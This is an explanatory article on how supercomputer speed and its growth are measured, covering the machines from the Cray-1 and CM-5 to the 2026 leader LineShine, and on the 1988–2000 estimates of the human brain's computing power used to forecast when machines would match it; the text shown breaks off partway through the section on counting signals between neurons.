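# Supercomputer Performance Since 1991 and the Forecasts of Brain-Scale Computing

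## How supercomputer speed and its growth are measured

A supercomputer is a computer with thousands of processors that work on one problem at once, usually a scientific simulation such as a weather forecast or a model of a nuclear explosion. The fastest one publicly known in June 1993, the CM-5 at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, could in theory perform 131 billion arithmetic operations per second. LineShine, in Shenzhen, China, ranked fastest in November 2026, could in theory perform 2.7 billion billion operations per second. Since the late 1980s, writers on computing have compared this growth with estimates of the human brain's computing power and predicted when machines would match it.

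Those predictions require a measure of computer speed, and there are several. LineShine's benchmark results range from 0.022 to 7.92 billion billion operations per second, depending on the program and the kind of arithmetic. At the average growth rate since 1993, an increase that large would take more than a decade.

### Operations and precision

Supercomputer speed is measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point number has a fractional part, and the machine stores it as a string of digits and an exponent. A gigaflop is 10^9 FLOP/s, a teraflop 10^12, a petaflop 10^15 and an exaflop 10^18.

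Precision is the number of bits a computer uses for each number. A 64-bit number holds about 16 decimal digits and a 16-bit number only about three. Shorter numbers need smaller multiplying circuits and less memory, so the same chip can process more of them per second. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) puts LineShine's theoretical limit at 2.7 exaflops for 64-bit numbers, 5.4 for 32-bit and about 11 for 16-bit. It also lists about 40 billion billion operations per second on 8-bit whole numbers. Lockwood (2026) writes in *ISC'26 recap* that LineShine has no 8-bit support, but he may have meant only floating-point numbers.

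TOP500, a project that has ranked the 500 fastest publicly reported supercomputers every June and November since 1993, uses a single precision so that its figures are comparable. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines an operation as one addition or one multiplication of 64-bit numbers. Comparing a 64-bit figure from 1993 with a 16-bit figure from 2026 would overstate growth by a factor of about four because of the difference in precision.

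### Peak performance

Peak performance, or Rpeak, is the speed a machine would reach if every arithmetic unit worked on every tick of the clock. Nobody measures it. It is a multiplication:

Rpeak = arithmetic units × operations per unit per clock cycle × clock cycles per second

LineShine has 22,680 nodes (separate computers on a shared network). Each node holds two processors of a Chinese design, the LX2, and each LX2 has 304 cores, which makes 13,789,440 cores in all. On every cycle a core can take two rows of eight 64-bit numbers, multiply each number in one row by each number in the other, and add the 64 products to 64 running totals. That is 64 multiplications and 64 additions, or 128 operations per cycle by Lockwood's count. The clock runs at 1.55 billion cycles per second. So:

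13,789,440 × 128 × 1.55 × 10^9 = 2.736 × 10^18 FLOP/s

The result agrees with the 2,735.82 petaflops in TOP500's *June 2026* (2026). *CerebroSim* (2026), which describes a brain simulator written for LineShine, gives 120.6 teraflops per node, so 22,680 nodes total about 2,735 petaflops.

Dongarra, Luszczek and Petitet (2002), in *The LINPACK Benchmark*, call peak performance a sort of speed of light for a given computer, since the manufacturer guarantees that no program will exceed it. LineShine's peak assumes work that fits the eight-by-eight pattern. *High-Order Spectral Element Methods for Wave Propagation on ARM Multicore CPU* (2026) puts the theoretical speed of the LX2's matrix units at about four times that of its ordinary vector instructions, so a program that cannot use the matrix units has a ceiling closer to 0.7 exaflops. The clock rate is also slightly uncertain, since the same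 paper gives 1.6 GHz rather than 1.55. The higher rate would raise the peak to 2.82 exaflops, level with that of El Capitan, the American machine that LineShine displaced from first place.

### Linpack, and why machines do well on it

TOP500 ranks machines by Rmax, their speed measured on the Linpack benchmark. Jack Dongarra and his colleagues first published Linpack timings in 1979, in an appendix to a software manual, to help users estimate how long their matrix problems would take. Hans Meuer and Erich Strohmaier of the University of Mannheim used the benchmark for the first TOP500 list. According to TOP500's *No 1. system in June 1993*, the project abandoned a fixed definition of "supercomputer" and adopted a measure that changes with the technology.

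The test requires solving *n* dense linear equations in *n* unknowns, meaning that practically every unknown appears in every equation. The standard elimination method takes about (2/3)*n*³ operations, and the machine's speed is that count divided by the running time in seconds. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* lets the owner choose *n* and tune the software freely. It forbids methods that need fewer operations than the formula gives, and it forbids solving the problem in low precision and then refining the answer.

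Scores are high because testers can choose *n* freely. A dense problem has *n*² coefficients but takes on the order of *n*³ operations, so a larger problem requires more arithmetic per coefficient. Fetching data from memory is slow compared with arithmetic, and the processors save time by reusing data they have already fetched. For LineShine's run, Dongarra gives an *n* of 37,647,359. A matrix of that size fills roughly 11 of the machine's 13 petabytes of memory. Solving the problem takes about 3.6 × 10^22 operations, or about 25 million per coefficient, and four and a half hours. LineShine reached 2.198 exaflops, 80% of its peak, while the CM-5 reached 59.7 gigaflops, 46% of its peak.

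The original version of the test fixed *n* at 100 and permitted no change to the code. Dongarra and colleagues list results for eight processors from around 2002, which reached between 11% and 46% of peak. Even so, they write that the speed a machine reaches on dense problems is "possibly still too high for some common applications to achieve", because these problems are so regular.

Many simulations instead lead to sparse equations, in which almost every coefficient is zero because each point in the model interacts only with its neighbors. The HPCG (High-Performance Conjugate Gradient) benchmark uses equations of this type. The best score on record in TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) is LineShine's 22 petaflops (0.022 exaflops), which is 0.8% of its peak.

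Such a low figure is unsurprising given the hardware. Each LX2 can read about 4 terabytes per second from its fastest memory, or 500 billion 64-bit numbers. Its arithmetic units can perform 60.3 trillion operations per second, so keeping them busy takes about 120 operations per number read. A sparse solver performs roughly two per coefficient, one multiplication and one addition, so memory speed alone limits it to less than 2% of peak. Japan's Fugaku has a fifth of LineShine's Linpack speed but achieves 73% of LineShine's HPCG score, which is 3% of Fugaku's own peak.

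Another benchmark, HPL-MxP, uses dense equations, as Linpack does, but allows low-precision arithmetic. The machine does most of the work in low precision and then corrects the answer to 64-bit accuracy. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) lists LineShine at 7.92 exaflops on this test, 3.6 times its Linpack speed and well above its 64-bit peak.

| Measure | What the machine computes | LineShine (exaflops) | Share of 64-bit peak |
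|---|---|---|---|
| Rpeak | Nothing (calculated from the hardware) | 2.736 | 100% |
| Rmax (Linpack) | Dense equations, 64-bit | 2.198 | 80% |
| HPCG | Sparse equations, 64-bit | 0.022 | 0.8% |
| HPL-MxP | Dense equations, mostly 16-bit | 7.92 | 289% |

### Doubling time

Growth by a constant factor each year means a constant doubling time. If performance rises from P1 to P2 over a period T, it has doubled ln(P2/P1) / ln 2 times, and each doubling took

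T × ln 2 / ln(P2/P1)

TOP500's *CM-5/1024* lists a peak of 131 gigaflops for the CM-5 in June 1993. LineShine's peak in June 2026 is 2,735,820,000 gigaflops, about 20.9 million times as high. Dividing the natural logarithm of 20.9 million (16.85) by that of 2 (0.693) gives 24.3 doublings in 33 years, an average of one every 16 months.

The peak formula also shows where the doublings came from. The CM-5 had 1,024 processors running at 32 million cycles per second, and its published peak implies four operations per processor per cycle. LineShine's clock is 48 times faster, which accounts for 5.6 doublings. Each of its cores does 32 times as many operations per cycle as a CM-5 processor, which accounts for another 5. The remaining 13.7 doublings, more than half the total, came from having 13,466 times as many cores as the CM-5 had processors.

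A doubling time calculated from two machines depends on which two are chosen, and over short periods it can be badly wrong. TOP500 (1994) ranked Intel's XP/S140 first in June 1994, with a Linpack speed of 143.4 gigaflops and a peak of 184. From the previous year's leader, the CM-5, to the XP/S140, the doubling time was under 10 months for Linpack speed and two years for peak speed. Fujitsu's Numerical Wind Tunnel ranked second but had a higher peak, 236 gigaflops. Using the highest peak on the list, regardless of rank, would have given a doubling time of 14 months.

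Longer periods dampen the effect without removing it. The Earth Simulator in Japan, the leader in TOP500 (2002), had a peak of 40.96 teraflops. Growth looks fast up to that machine and slower after it:

| From | To | Measure | Doublings | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CM-5, June 1993 | XP/S140, June 1994 | Linpack | 1.3 | 9.5 |
| CM-5, June 1993 | XP/S140, June 1994 | Peak | 0.5 | 24.5 |
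| CM-5, June 1993 | Earth Simulator, Nov. 2002 | Peak | 8.3 | 13.6 |
| Earth Simulator, Nov. 2002 | LineShine, June 2026 | Peak | 16.0 | 17.7 |
| CM-5, June 1993 | LineShine, June 2026 | Peak | 24.3 | 16.3 |
| CM-5, June 1993 | LineShine, June 2026 | Linpack | 25.1 | 15.8 |

LineShine is faster than El Capitan on Linpack, but its peak is 3% lower, so the formula gives a meaningless negative doubling time for the leader's peak.

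Estimating the doubling time from all the lists is safer than using only two. If growth is exponential and steady, the natural logarithm of performance plotted against the date forms a straight line, and the doubling time is ln 2 divided by the slope of the line that best fits all the points. A single unusual machine has little effect on this estimate, and the fit also gives a margin of error, which two endpoints cannot. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) uses this method on the chips that Nvidia sells for data centers and reports a 90% confidence interval with every doubling time. The same method can be applied to supercomputers using Our World in Data's *Computational capacity of the fastest supercomputers* (2026), which gives the best Linpack result of each year from 1993 to 2025.

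A fitted line has its own weaknesses. A leading machine often keeps its place for years, so neighboring points are not independent and the calculated margin of error is too narrow. The line also assumes a constant growth rate, but *Green HPC* (2024), an analysis of the TOP500 lists, finds a clear slowdown from the second half of 2013. Nor can a fit correct for missing machines. TOP500 depends on what owners submit, and Lockwood points out that it still lacks giant AI systems.

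Published average doubling times are also worth checking against the starting and final speeds. *Green HPC* gives an average of 1.87 years for Rmax, which cannot describe the leading machine over the whole period. At that pace, performance would have grown about 200,000-fold in 33 years, but the leader's Linpack speed grew 37 million-fold. The figure may be an average of many separate doubling times, in which slow periods count heavily.

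### How a brain forecast is built

A forecast of brain-scale computing applies the same arithmetic to the future. The forecaster starts with a brain estimate, the number of operations per second a computer would need to match the human brain, and divides it by the speed of today's fastest machine. The base-2 logarithm of the result is the number of doublings still needed, and multiplying that by the doubling time gives the time remaining. For example, a purely illustrative brain estimate of 10^21 FLOP/s is 366 times LineShine's peak, or 8.5 doublings. At 16.3 months per doubling, a machine would reach that speed around the start of 2038. The brain estimate, the speed credited to today's machine, and the doubling time can each be wrong.

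The forecast date depends on the logarithms of the brain estimate and the machine's speed, so even an enormous error in either has a much smaller effect on the date. If the brain needs a thousand times more computing power than the forecaster supposed, the date moves by ten doublings, or 13 to 14 years. If brain-like programs run on LineShine at its HPCG speed rather than its peak, they run 124 times slower, which delays the date by seven doublings, or a little over nine years. An error in the doubling time multiplies the whole wait, so it matters more the further off the target is. At 24 months per doubling, the illustrative date moves from 2038 to 2043. With a brain estimate a thousand times higher, the same change in doubling time moves the date from 2051 to 2063.

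## 1976 to 1997: from the Cray-1 to the first teraflop machine

Growth rates for supercomputers often start from the Cray-1, which had a single very fast processor. *Experience with the CRAY-1 computer at the Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory* reports that the first one arrived at Los Alamos on 1 April 1976 and went into productive use on 1 October, after six months of tests. Its peak was 160 megaflops (million floating-point operations per second). In November 1997 the fastest machine on the TOP500 list, ASCI Red at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, had a peak 11,440 times as high. It had 9,152 processors, each only 25% faster than the Cray-1.

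### How the Cray-1 worked

Earlier processors needed a separate instruction for every addition or multiplication. The CDC 7600, the Cray-1's predecessor, could start at most one instruction per clock cycle, so it could not exceed one floating-point operation per cycle. University of Edinburgh's *The CRAY-1* explains how vector instructions removed this limit. A vector is a list of numbers, and a single Cray-1 instruction applied the same operation to up to 64 pairs of numbers. The machine processed lists of 150 numbers in groups of 64, 64 and then 22.

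The adder worked like an assembly line. One addition took six cycles, but the adder split it into stages and accepted a new pair of numbers on every cycle. Sixty-four additions therefore took 6 + 63 = 69 cycles instead of 384. The multiplier was a separate assembly line, and the processor could start it one cycle after the adder. Once both were full, the Cray-1 produced one sum and one product on every cycle, and its clock ran at 80 million cycles per second:

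2 × 80 × 10^6 = 160 × 10^6 FLOP/s

While the two units worked through their 64 pairs, the processor had time to issue about 60 other instructions.

Some sources credit the Cray-1 with 240 megaflops instead. The machine could feed the results of one unit straight into the next, a technique called chaining. Computer-history.info's *The Cray-1 System* says a chain of three units could produce up to 240 megaflops, but only for the time it took 64 numbers to pass through. The lower figure counts only additions and multiplications, as TOP500 does, so it is better for comparisons with later machines.

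### Why single vector processors improved slowly

Engineers could speed up a vector processor by raising its clock rate or by adding pipelines, which work in parallel like assembly lines. Fujitsu did both for Japan's Numerical Wind Tunnel in 1993. Its clock ran at 105 million cycles per second, only 32% faster than the Cray-1's 17 years earlier. TOP500's *No. 1 system in November 1993 and November 1994 to December 1995* describes four pipelines per processor, each able to do two multiplications and two additions per cycle, for a total of 16 operations, compared with the Cray-1's two. Each processor had a peak of about 1.7 gigaflops, 10.5 times that of a Cray-1, and most of the gain came from the extra pipelines.

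Clock rates were hard to raise because signals had to travel between parts of the machine within a cycle or a few cycles, and because faster circuits gave off more heat. Adding pipelines brought diminishing returns. The Cray-1's single adder needed 69 cycles for 64 additions, and 5 of those cycles, or 7%, were used to fill the pipeline. Eight adders with the same six stages would finish in 13 cycles, but filling the pipelines would still take 5 of them, or 38%. Longer vectors reduce the share of time used to fill the pipelines, but only if the program has long lists of numbers to process.

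The fastest vector processors in the top ten of TOP500 (1994) were in Hitachi's S-3800 and ran at 8 gigaflops each. They were 50 times as fast as the Cray-1 of 18 years earlier, which is one doubling every 39 months. Processor speed grew even more slowly at Cray Research, whose Y-MP of 1988 had eight processors with a peak of 333 megaflops each, about twice that of the Cray-1.

### How ordinary processors overtook them

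The alternative, called massively parallel computing, was to connect hundreds or thousands of cheaper processors, each with its own memory, through a network. The programmer divides the problem among the processors, which exchange intermediate results as needed.

The cheaper processors had a much larger market. When Hans Meuer and Erich Strohmaier planned the first TOP500 list, they knew of several hundred vector supercomputers worldwide and were fairly sure there were fewer than a thousand. Makers of vector processors had to recover their design costs from that market, while makers of chips for personal computers and workstations sold millions of them. Intel vice president Ed Masi said in the company's *One Trillion-Operations-Per-Second!* (1996) that off-the-shelf parts let the government use "the R&D muscle of the marketplace".

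The processors in Intel's Paragon computers of 1993 had a peak of 50 megaflops each. Those in Intel's ASCI Red, less than four years later, had a peak of 200. Peak speed per processor thus doubled about every 22 months, compared with every 39 months for vector processors.

But parallel machines had to spend part of their time passing data between processors. TOP500 (1993) lists two machines with the same peak, 25.6 gigaflops. NEC's SX-3/44R had four vector processors and reached 23.2 gigaflops on Linpack, or 91% of its peak. Intel's Paragon XP/S35 had 512 processors and reached 15.2 gigaflops, or 59%.

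This handicap could be reduced. Seven months later, a Paragon with 3,680 processors reached 78% of its peak speed. Vector processors lost less speed to communication, but four of them were still slower than several thousand ordinary processors.

The two kinds of machine also overlapped. The Numerical Wind Tunnel was a parallel machine with 140 vector processors connected by a network, and it led the list for most of the time from late 1993 to the end of 1995.

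### The record holders from 1991 to 1997

The TOP500 list begins in June 1993, so the speeds of earlier machines have to come from other sources. Mattson and Henry's *An Overview of the Intel TFLOPS Supercomputer* lists Linpack records from 1990 onward. Its record holder for 1991 is Intel's Touchstone Delta, which reached 13.9 gigaflops with 512 processors. The paper gives no peak speed for the Delta, but if its processors matched the 50 megaflops that TOP500 lists for each Paragon processor, the peak was about 26 gigaflops.

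The CM-5 could be dated to 1991, 1992 or 1993. Thinking Machines introduced the design in 1991, and Mattson and Henry date its Linpack result of 59.7 gigaflops to 1992. TOP500 ranked the CM-5 at Los Alamos first in June 1993 and second in November, so chronologies that put it first in November 1993 are wrong. Our World in Data's year-by-year series omits the CM-5 because the Numerical Wind Tunnel overtook it later in 1993.

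The Numerical Wind Tunnel may have been faster than the CM-5 in June 1993. IPSJ Computer Museum's *Numerical Wind Tunnel* dates its first operation to January of that year. If it had all its processors by June, its peak performance was 80% higher than the CM-5's.

| Machine | Date | Processors | Peak (gigaflops) | Linpack (gigaflops) | Linpack as share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touchstone Delta (Intel) | 1991 | 512 | about 26 (estimate) | 13.9 | about 54% |
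| CM-5 (Thinking Machines) | June 1993 | 1,024 | 131 | 59.7 | 46% |
| Numerical Wind Tunnel (Fujitsu) | Nov. 1993 | 140 | 236 | 124 | 53% |
| Paragon XP/S140 (Intel) | June 1994 | 3,680 | 184 | 143.4 | 78% |
| Numerical Wind Tunnel | Nov. 1994 | 140 or 167 | 236 or 281 | 170 | 72% or 60% |
| SR2201 (Hitachi) | June 1996 | 1,024 | 307 | 220.4 | 72% |
| CP-PACS (Hitachi) | Nov. 1996 | 2,048 | 614 | 368.2 | 60% |
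| ASCI Red (Intel) | June 1997 | 7,264 | 1,453 | 1,068 | 74% |
| ASCI Red | Nov. 1997 | 9,152 | 1,830 | 1,338 | 73% |

TOP500's records conflict on the Numerical Wind Tunnel's peak performance in November 1994. TOP500's history of the machine attributes its return to first place to an upgrade to 167 processors, but the site's rankings page still lists 140 processors and the old peak through 1995. The updated list in TOP500 (1996) shows 166 processors and a peak of 280 gigaflops by mid-1996, when the machine ranked second to Hitachi's SR2201 at the University of Tokyo. The University of Tsukuba's CP-PACS, with twice the SR2201's processor count and peak, took first place in November 1996.

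Mattson and Henry, who both worked for Intel, give a different sequence of record holders. They report that an Intel Paragon with 6,768 processors reached 281 gigaflops in 1994. The Numerical Wind Tunnel led the TOP500 list with 170 gigaflops until the end of 1995. By their account, neither the Numerical Wind Tunnel nor the SR2201 ever held the Linpack record.

Both sequences end with ASCI Red. Route Fifty's *DOE picks Intel to Build teraflops machine* (September 1995) reported a $46 million agreement for the computer, which was to have more than 9,000 processors and reach a teraflop by the end of 1996. That is about $5,000 per processor, including memory and network. Each processor was a Pentium Pro, which Intel also sold for desktop computers, and was slightly faster than a Cray-1.

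Intel met the deadline with three-quarters of the machine, which was still at the company's plant in Oregon. Time's *Computing reaches record speed* reports that the computer first passed a teraflop unofficially on 4 December 1996, and that a test the following week confirmed 1.06 teraflops. That test used 7,264 processors and took an hour and 20 minutes, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia Putting Expertise in Advanced Software Applications into Teraflops Supercomputer*. The result came too late for TOP500's November list, so a teraflop machine first appears on the June 1997 list. The full computer reached 1.34 teraflops that month, but TOP500's *ASCI Red* shows it only from November.

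Keeping so many processors running had looked like a serious obstacle. In Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia’s ASCI Red, world’s first teraflop supercomputer, is decommissioned*, Intel's Justin Rattner recalls that a machine with 10,000 processors had at first "seemed ludicrous". The designers had predicted a hardware interruption every 27 hours on average, but ASCI Red averaged several hundred hours between interruptions.

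### Starting a series in 1991

A series starting in 1991 needs other figures for the years before the TOP500 data begins, and for many early machines the available figure is the maker's peak speed. Comparing an early machine's peak with a later machine's Linpack speed makes growth look slower than it was. The doubling time from the Cray-1 to the CM-5 is 21 months using peak speeds for both machines, but 24 months using the CM-5's Linpack speed instead of its peak.

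The same error has less effect over a longer series. Linpack speed doubled 6.3 times in about six years between the Delta in 1991 and ASCI Red in June 1997, or once every 11 to 12 months. Starting from the Delta's estimated peak instead removes 0.9 of a doubling and lengthens the doubling time to 13 months. Over the 35 years from the Delta to LineShine, the same substitution lengthens the doubling time by only half a month.

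The doubling time also depends on how the machines are dated. If the 1,024-processor CM-5 dates from mid-1992, as Mattson and Henry's table suggests, rather than June 1993, the doubling time for peak speed between the CM-5 and ASCI Red rises from 14 months to 17.

The growth rate also depends on which machine comes first. Mattson and Henry's table starts in 1990 with an Intel computer at 2.6 gigaflops and contains only massively parallel machines. It leaves out vector machines such as NEC's SX-3 at Canada's weather service, which was running by 1992 and had a Linpack speed of 20 gigaflops, faster than the Delta's 13.9. The growth from the 1990 Intel computer to ASCI Red is partly parallel machines catching up with vector machines, so it overstates how fast the overall record was rising.

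### How fast peak speed grew, and why

Growth in peak speed can come from using more processors or from making each one faster, and the table separates the two.

| From | To | Growth in peak | From more processors | From faster processors | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cray-1, April 1976 | CM-5, June 1993 | 819× | 1,024× | 0.8× | 21.3 |
| Cray-1, April 1976 | Numerical Wind Tunnel, Nov. 1993 | 1,474× | 140× | 10.5× | 20.0 |
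| CM-5, June 1993 | ASCI Red, June 1997 | 11.1× | 7.1× | 1.6× | 13.8 |
| Numerical Wind Tunnel, Nov. 1993 | ASCI Red, June 1997 | 6.2× | 51.9× | 0.12× | 16.4 |
| Paragon XP/S140, June 1994 | ASCI Red, June 1997 | 7.9× | 2.0× | 4.0× | 12.1 |
| Cray-1, April 1976 | ASCI Red, June 1997 | 9,080× | 7,264× | 1.25× | 19.3 |

The CM-5 was faster than the Cray-1 only because it used 1,024 processors instead of one. Each processor had a peak of 128 megaflops, a fifth less than the Cray-1's, and a clock less than half as fast.

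Growth sped up after 1993, but using the CM-5 as the dividing point exaggerates the change. Its peak was low for 1993, which lengthens the doubling time before it and shortens the one after it. The doubling time falls from 21 months to 14 if the CM-5 is the dividing point, and from 20 months to 16 if it is the Numerical Wind Tunnel, which had the highest peak of its time.

The share of growth after 1993 that came from better chips depends even more on which machines are compared. ASCI Red's processors were 1.6 times as fast as the CM-5's but an eighth as fast as the Numerical Wind Tunnel's. The fairest comparison is probably with the Paragon XP/S140, since Intel built both machines for the same laboratory and used its own mass-produced chips in each. Between those two machines, faster processors account for two of the three doublings in performance, and more processors account for the third.

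Linpack speed rose faster than peak speed from the CM-5 to ASCI Red in June 1997, doubling every 11.5 months rather than every 13.8. The difference arose because Linpack speed went from 46% of peak on the CM-5 to 74% on ASCI Red. Since Linpack speed cannot exceed peak, further improvement in this share could add less than half a doubling. A forecaster who extended the Linpack trend of the mid-1990s would therefore have counted on gains that could not continue.

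### What governments paid for

Public money paid for most of these machines. The US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, supported the Touchstone project that produced the Delta. In December 1991, President George H. W. Bush signed the High Performance Computing Act, which set up a joint program across federal agencies that covered research on faster computers, software for scientific problems and a high-speed network between universities and laboratories. ASCI Red passed a teraflop in December 1996. In Intel's announcement, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary said that government, industry and academia had set that goal four years earlier, when it was unclear whether anyone could build such a machine.

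Japan's National Aerospace Laboratory and Fujitsu developed the Numerical Wind Tunnel to simulate airflow. According to TOP500, it was the first supercomputer to sustain close to 100 gigaflops on a wide range of fluid-dynamics programs.

ASCI Red came from a nuclear-weapons program. The United States had stopped testing nuclear weapons, and the Department of Energy had to keep its arsenal safe and reliable without tests. In 1995 the department launched the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI), which Mattson and Henry describe as a five-year, $900 million program. ASCI Red, Sandia's machine, cost about 5% of that. The rest was for research and for more computers at the three weapons laboratories, including two with peaks of about three teraflops planned for 1998 and 1999.

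TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 1997 to June 2000* describes ASCI as a completely new source of funds at a time when vector computers were losing importance. Commercial demand alone might not have produced ASCI Red so soon. Intel had already closed its supercomputer division before the machine launched.

The program aimed to get fast machines sooner than the market would deliver them. Department of Energy scientists had concluded that their simulations needed 100 teraflops. According to Mattson and Henry, the industry would have reached that speed eventually, but the department needed it early in the twenty-first century. Reaching 100 teraflops from ASCI Red's 1.83 required 5.8 doublings. A machine with that peak would have arrived in early 2008 at the pace set between the Cray-1 and the CM-5, or in mid-2004 at the faster pace between the CM-5 and ASCI Red.

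## 1988 to 2000: the first estimates of the brain's computing power

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated that matching human behavior would take 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second), or 10^14 instructions per second. The Department of Energy wanted the same number of floating-point operations per second, 100 teraflops, for its weapons simulations. Other estimates of the brain's computing power from 1989 to 1998 range from 10^12 to 2.5 × 10^17 operations per second. The highest is 18 doublings above the lowest, or 18 to 27 years of growth at one doubling every 12 to 18 months.

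Moravec took a piece of the nervous system whose job a computer could already do, worked out how much computing the job requires, and scaled that up to the whole brain. Most of the others counted the signals that pass between nerve cells. In a much later report, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, calls Moravec's approach the "functional method" and counting signals the "mechanistic method".

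### Scaling up from the retina

The retina is a sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, with about 100 million neurons (nerve cells). It sends signals to the brain along the million fibers of the optic nerve. Each fiber reports on one small patch of the image, chiefly on edges and movement. Robot-vision programs search camera images for the same things. Moravec had worked on such programs since the early 1970s and put the cost of one detection at about 100 computer instructions. He took the retina to process ten images a second:

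10^6 patches × 10 images per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second

The brain has a volume of about 1,500 cubic centimeters, which Moravec gives as 100,000 times that of the retina:

10^9 × 100,000 = 10^14 instructions per second

The ratio of 100,000 between the volumes of the brain and the retina is rough. Moravec describes the retina as under a square centimeter and half a millimeter thick. Its volume is therefore at most 0.05 cubic centimeters, which makes the brain at least 30,000 times as large. The ratio reaches 100,000 only if the retina's volume is 0.015 cubic centimeters. A later version, quoted in the Foresight Institute's *early retirement how soon*, uses weight instead. It divides the brain's 1,500 grams by the retina's 0.02 grams of processing tissue to get a ratio of 75,000, and rounds the final estimate up to 10^14. These differences amount to less than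 two doublings.

Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose tenfold when he scaled up from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), his history of his estimates, begins in 1974, when he compared switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits and got 10^12 operations per second. For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he estimated 10^9 operations per second for the retina, scaled that up by neuron count and got 10^13 for the brain. His *The Universal Robot* restates this as one Cray-2, a leading supercomputer of the 1980s, for the retina and ten thousand of them for the brain. In the 1990s he switched to volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14.

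The 1988 figure depends on the brain having 10^12 neurons, 10,000 times as many as the retina. By 1998 Moravec put the number at 10^11. Scaling by that neuron count gives only 10^12 operations per second, a speed that ASCI Red had passed in December 1996. Supercomputers had therefore already matched the brain when Moravec wrote in 1998 if the estimate is scaled by neuron count, but still had years to go if it is scaled by volume.

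Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist, made a similar calculation in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989). He assumed that each fiber's signal takes about 100 additions and that the retina repeats them 100 times a second, so the whole retina performs 10^10 additions per second. He then scaled this up to the brain by neuron count. The textbook he used put the number of neurons in the brain between 10^10 and 10^12, so his estimate for the brain is 10^12 to 10^14 additions per second. Merkle calls this good agreement with Moravec's 1988 figure. However, his estimate for the retina is ten times higher than Moravec's, and the middle of his range of scaling factors is ten times lower, so the two differences cancel.

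In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg, a researcher in computational neuroscience, doubted that the retina and the rest of the brain compute at the same density. He argued that the retina is a highly optimized, repetitive structure that has to be flat to work, while the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, is a dense three-dimensional network that may do more computing in the same space. He preferred to scale by neuron count, with a brain-to-retina ratio of 1,000 to 10,000, and concluded that Moravec's figure might be ten to a hundred times too small. This conclusion is mistaken, because a smaller ratio lowers the estimate, in this case to between 10^12 and 10^13.

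Moravec conceded that the retina is "untypical" and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing program to compare it with. He defended scaling by volume on evolutionary grounds. Two small neurons use as much of the body's resources as one neuron of twice the size, so evolution should maximize computing per unit of volume, not per neuron. He could not say whether relying on the retina made his estimate of 10^14 too high or too low. Because vision is so important and the retina must be so thin, evolution may have packed it unusually tightly, which would make the estimate too high. But the rest of the brain does not have to be transparent, which gave evolution more freedom there and could make the estimate too low. *ripples and puddles* adds only that the brain's other neurons each seem to do about as much work as those of the visual system.

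In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that 10^14, the figure scaled up from the retina, was more likely too high than too low. Evolution has probably streamlined low-level tasks like edge detection, so he expected more redundancy in the cortex than in the retina. In a 2005 postscript, he reported that a similar calculation from the early stages of hearing also gives 10^14. This provides some support for the figure, but both calculations start from the first stages of a sense, where the task is simple enough for engineers to copy. Nobody could repeat them for planning or language, because no program did those jobs as well as a brain.

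One advantage of starting from the function of whole tissue is that the estimate includes any computing done inside the cells. Paul Hughes, another commentator, objected that microtubules, protein structures inside each neuron, might take part in the brain's computing and raise the requirement at least a hundredfold. Moravec replied that his figure already covered any such activity in the retina, because he had compared the output of the whole retina with that of a program.

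### Moravec's cross-checks and the missing software

Moravec tested his figure against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used specialized chips to examine 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue matched the chess performance of an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, or 1/30 of the brain estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain's computing power to chess with an efficiency of 1/30.

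Nothing determines that fraction, though. Moravec also rates people at under a millionth of a MIPS for general calculation, an efficiency below one part in 10^14. If efficiency varies that much between arithmetic and chess, a brain estimate of 10^13 or 10^16 would fit Kasparov's defeat about as well as Moravec's.

His other check, which also appears in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), starts from the brain's memory capacity. Synapses are the junctions between neurons, and Moravec guesses that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores about one byte, or 100 million megabytes in all. Computers have long had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS, so a computer with that much memory would run at about 100 million MIPS. But this ratio is weak evidence about neurons, because it results from customers choosing between more memory and more speed.

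The figure of 10^14 instructions per second also depends on software that did not exist. It allows 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 10^11 neurons. Moravec admits that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. He assumes efficient programs that reproduce what a group of about 1,000 neurons does without modeling each one.

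Detailed simulation takes far more computing power. A web forum thread with the same title as Moravec's paper, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, quotes a 1985 *Byte* magazine article saying that a Cray supercomputer would need at least several minutes to fully simulate a hundredth of a second of a single retinal cell's activity. At three minutes, the simulation would run 18,000 times slower than real time, and simulating all 100 million of the retina's neurons in real time would take nearly two trillion Crays, compared with one in Moravec's estimate.

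Bostrom added that engineers might not learn how to replace groups of 1,000 neurons with substitutes that need less computation until they have built a whole brain neuron by neuron. In that case, the first human-level machine would need far more than Moravec's figure of 10^14 operations per second, and only its successors could run on that amount.

### Counting signals between neurons

A neuron sends its output as brief electrical pulses along a fiber called an axon, and each pulse reaches other neurons across hundreds or thousands of synapses. The counting method treats every crossing of a synapse as work for the computer:

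operations per second = neurons × synapses per neuron × pulses per second × operations per crossing

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, used it in a magazine column, *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence* (1992), and gave the same result in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He assumed 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, every connection making about 200 calculations a second:

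10^11 × 1,000 × 200 = 2 × 10^16

Bostrom assumed more synapses, a lower rate and 5 bits of information in each signal:

10^11 × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10^17

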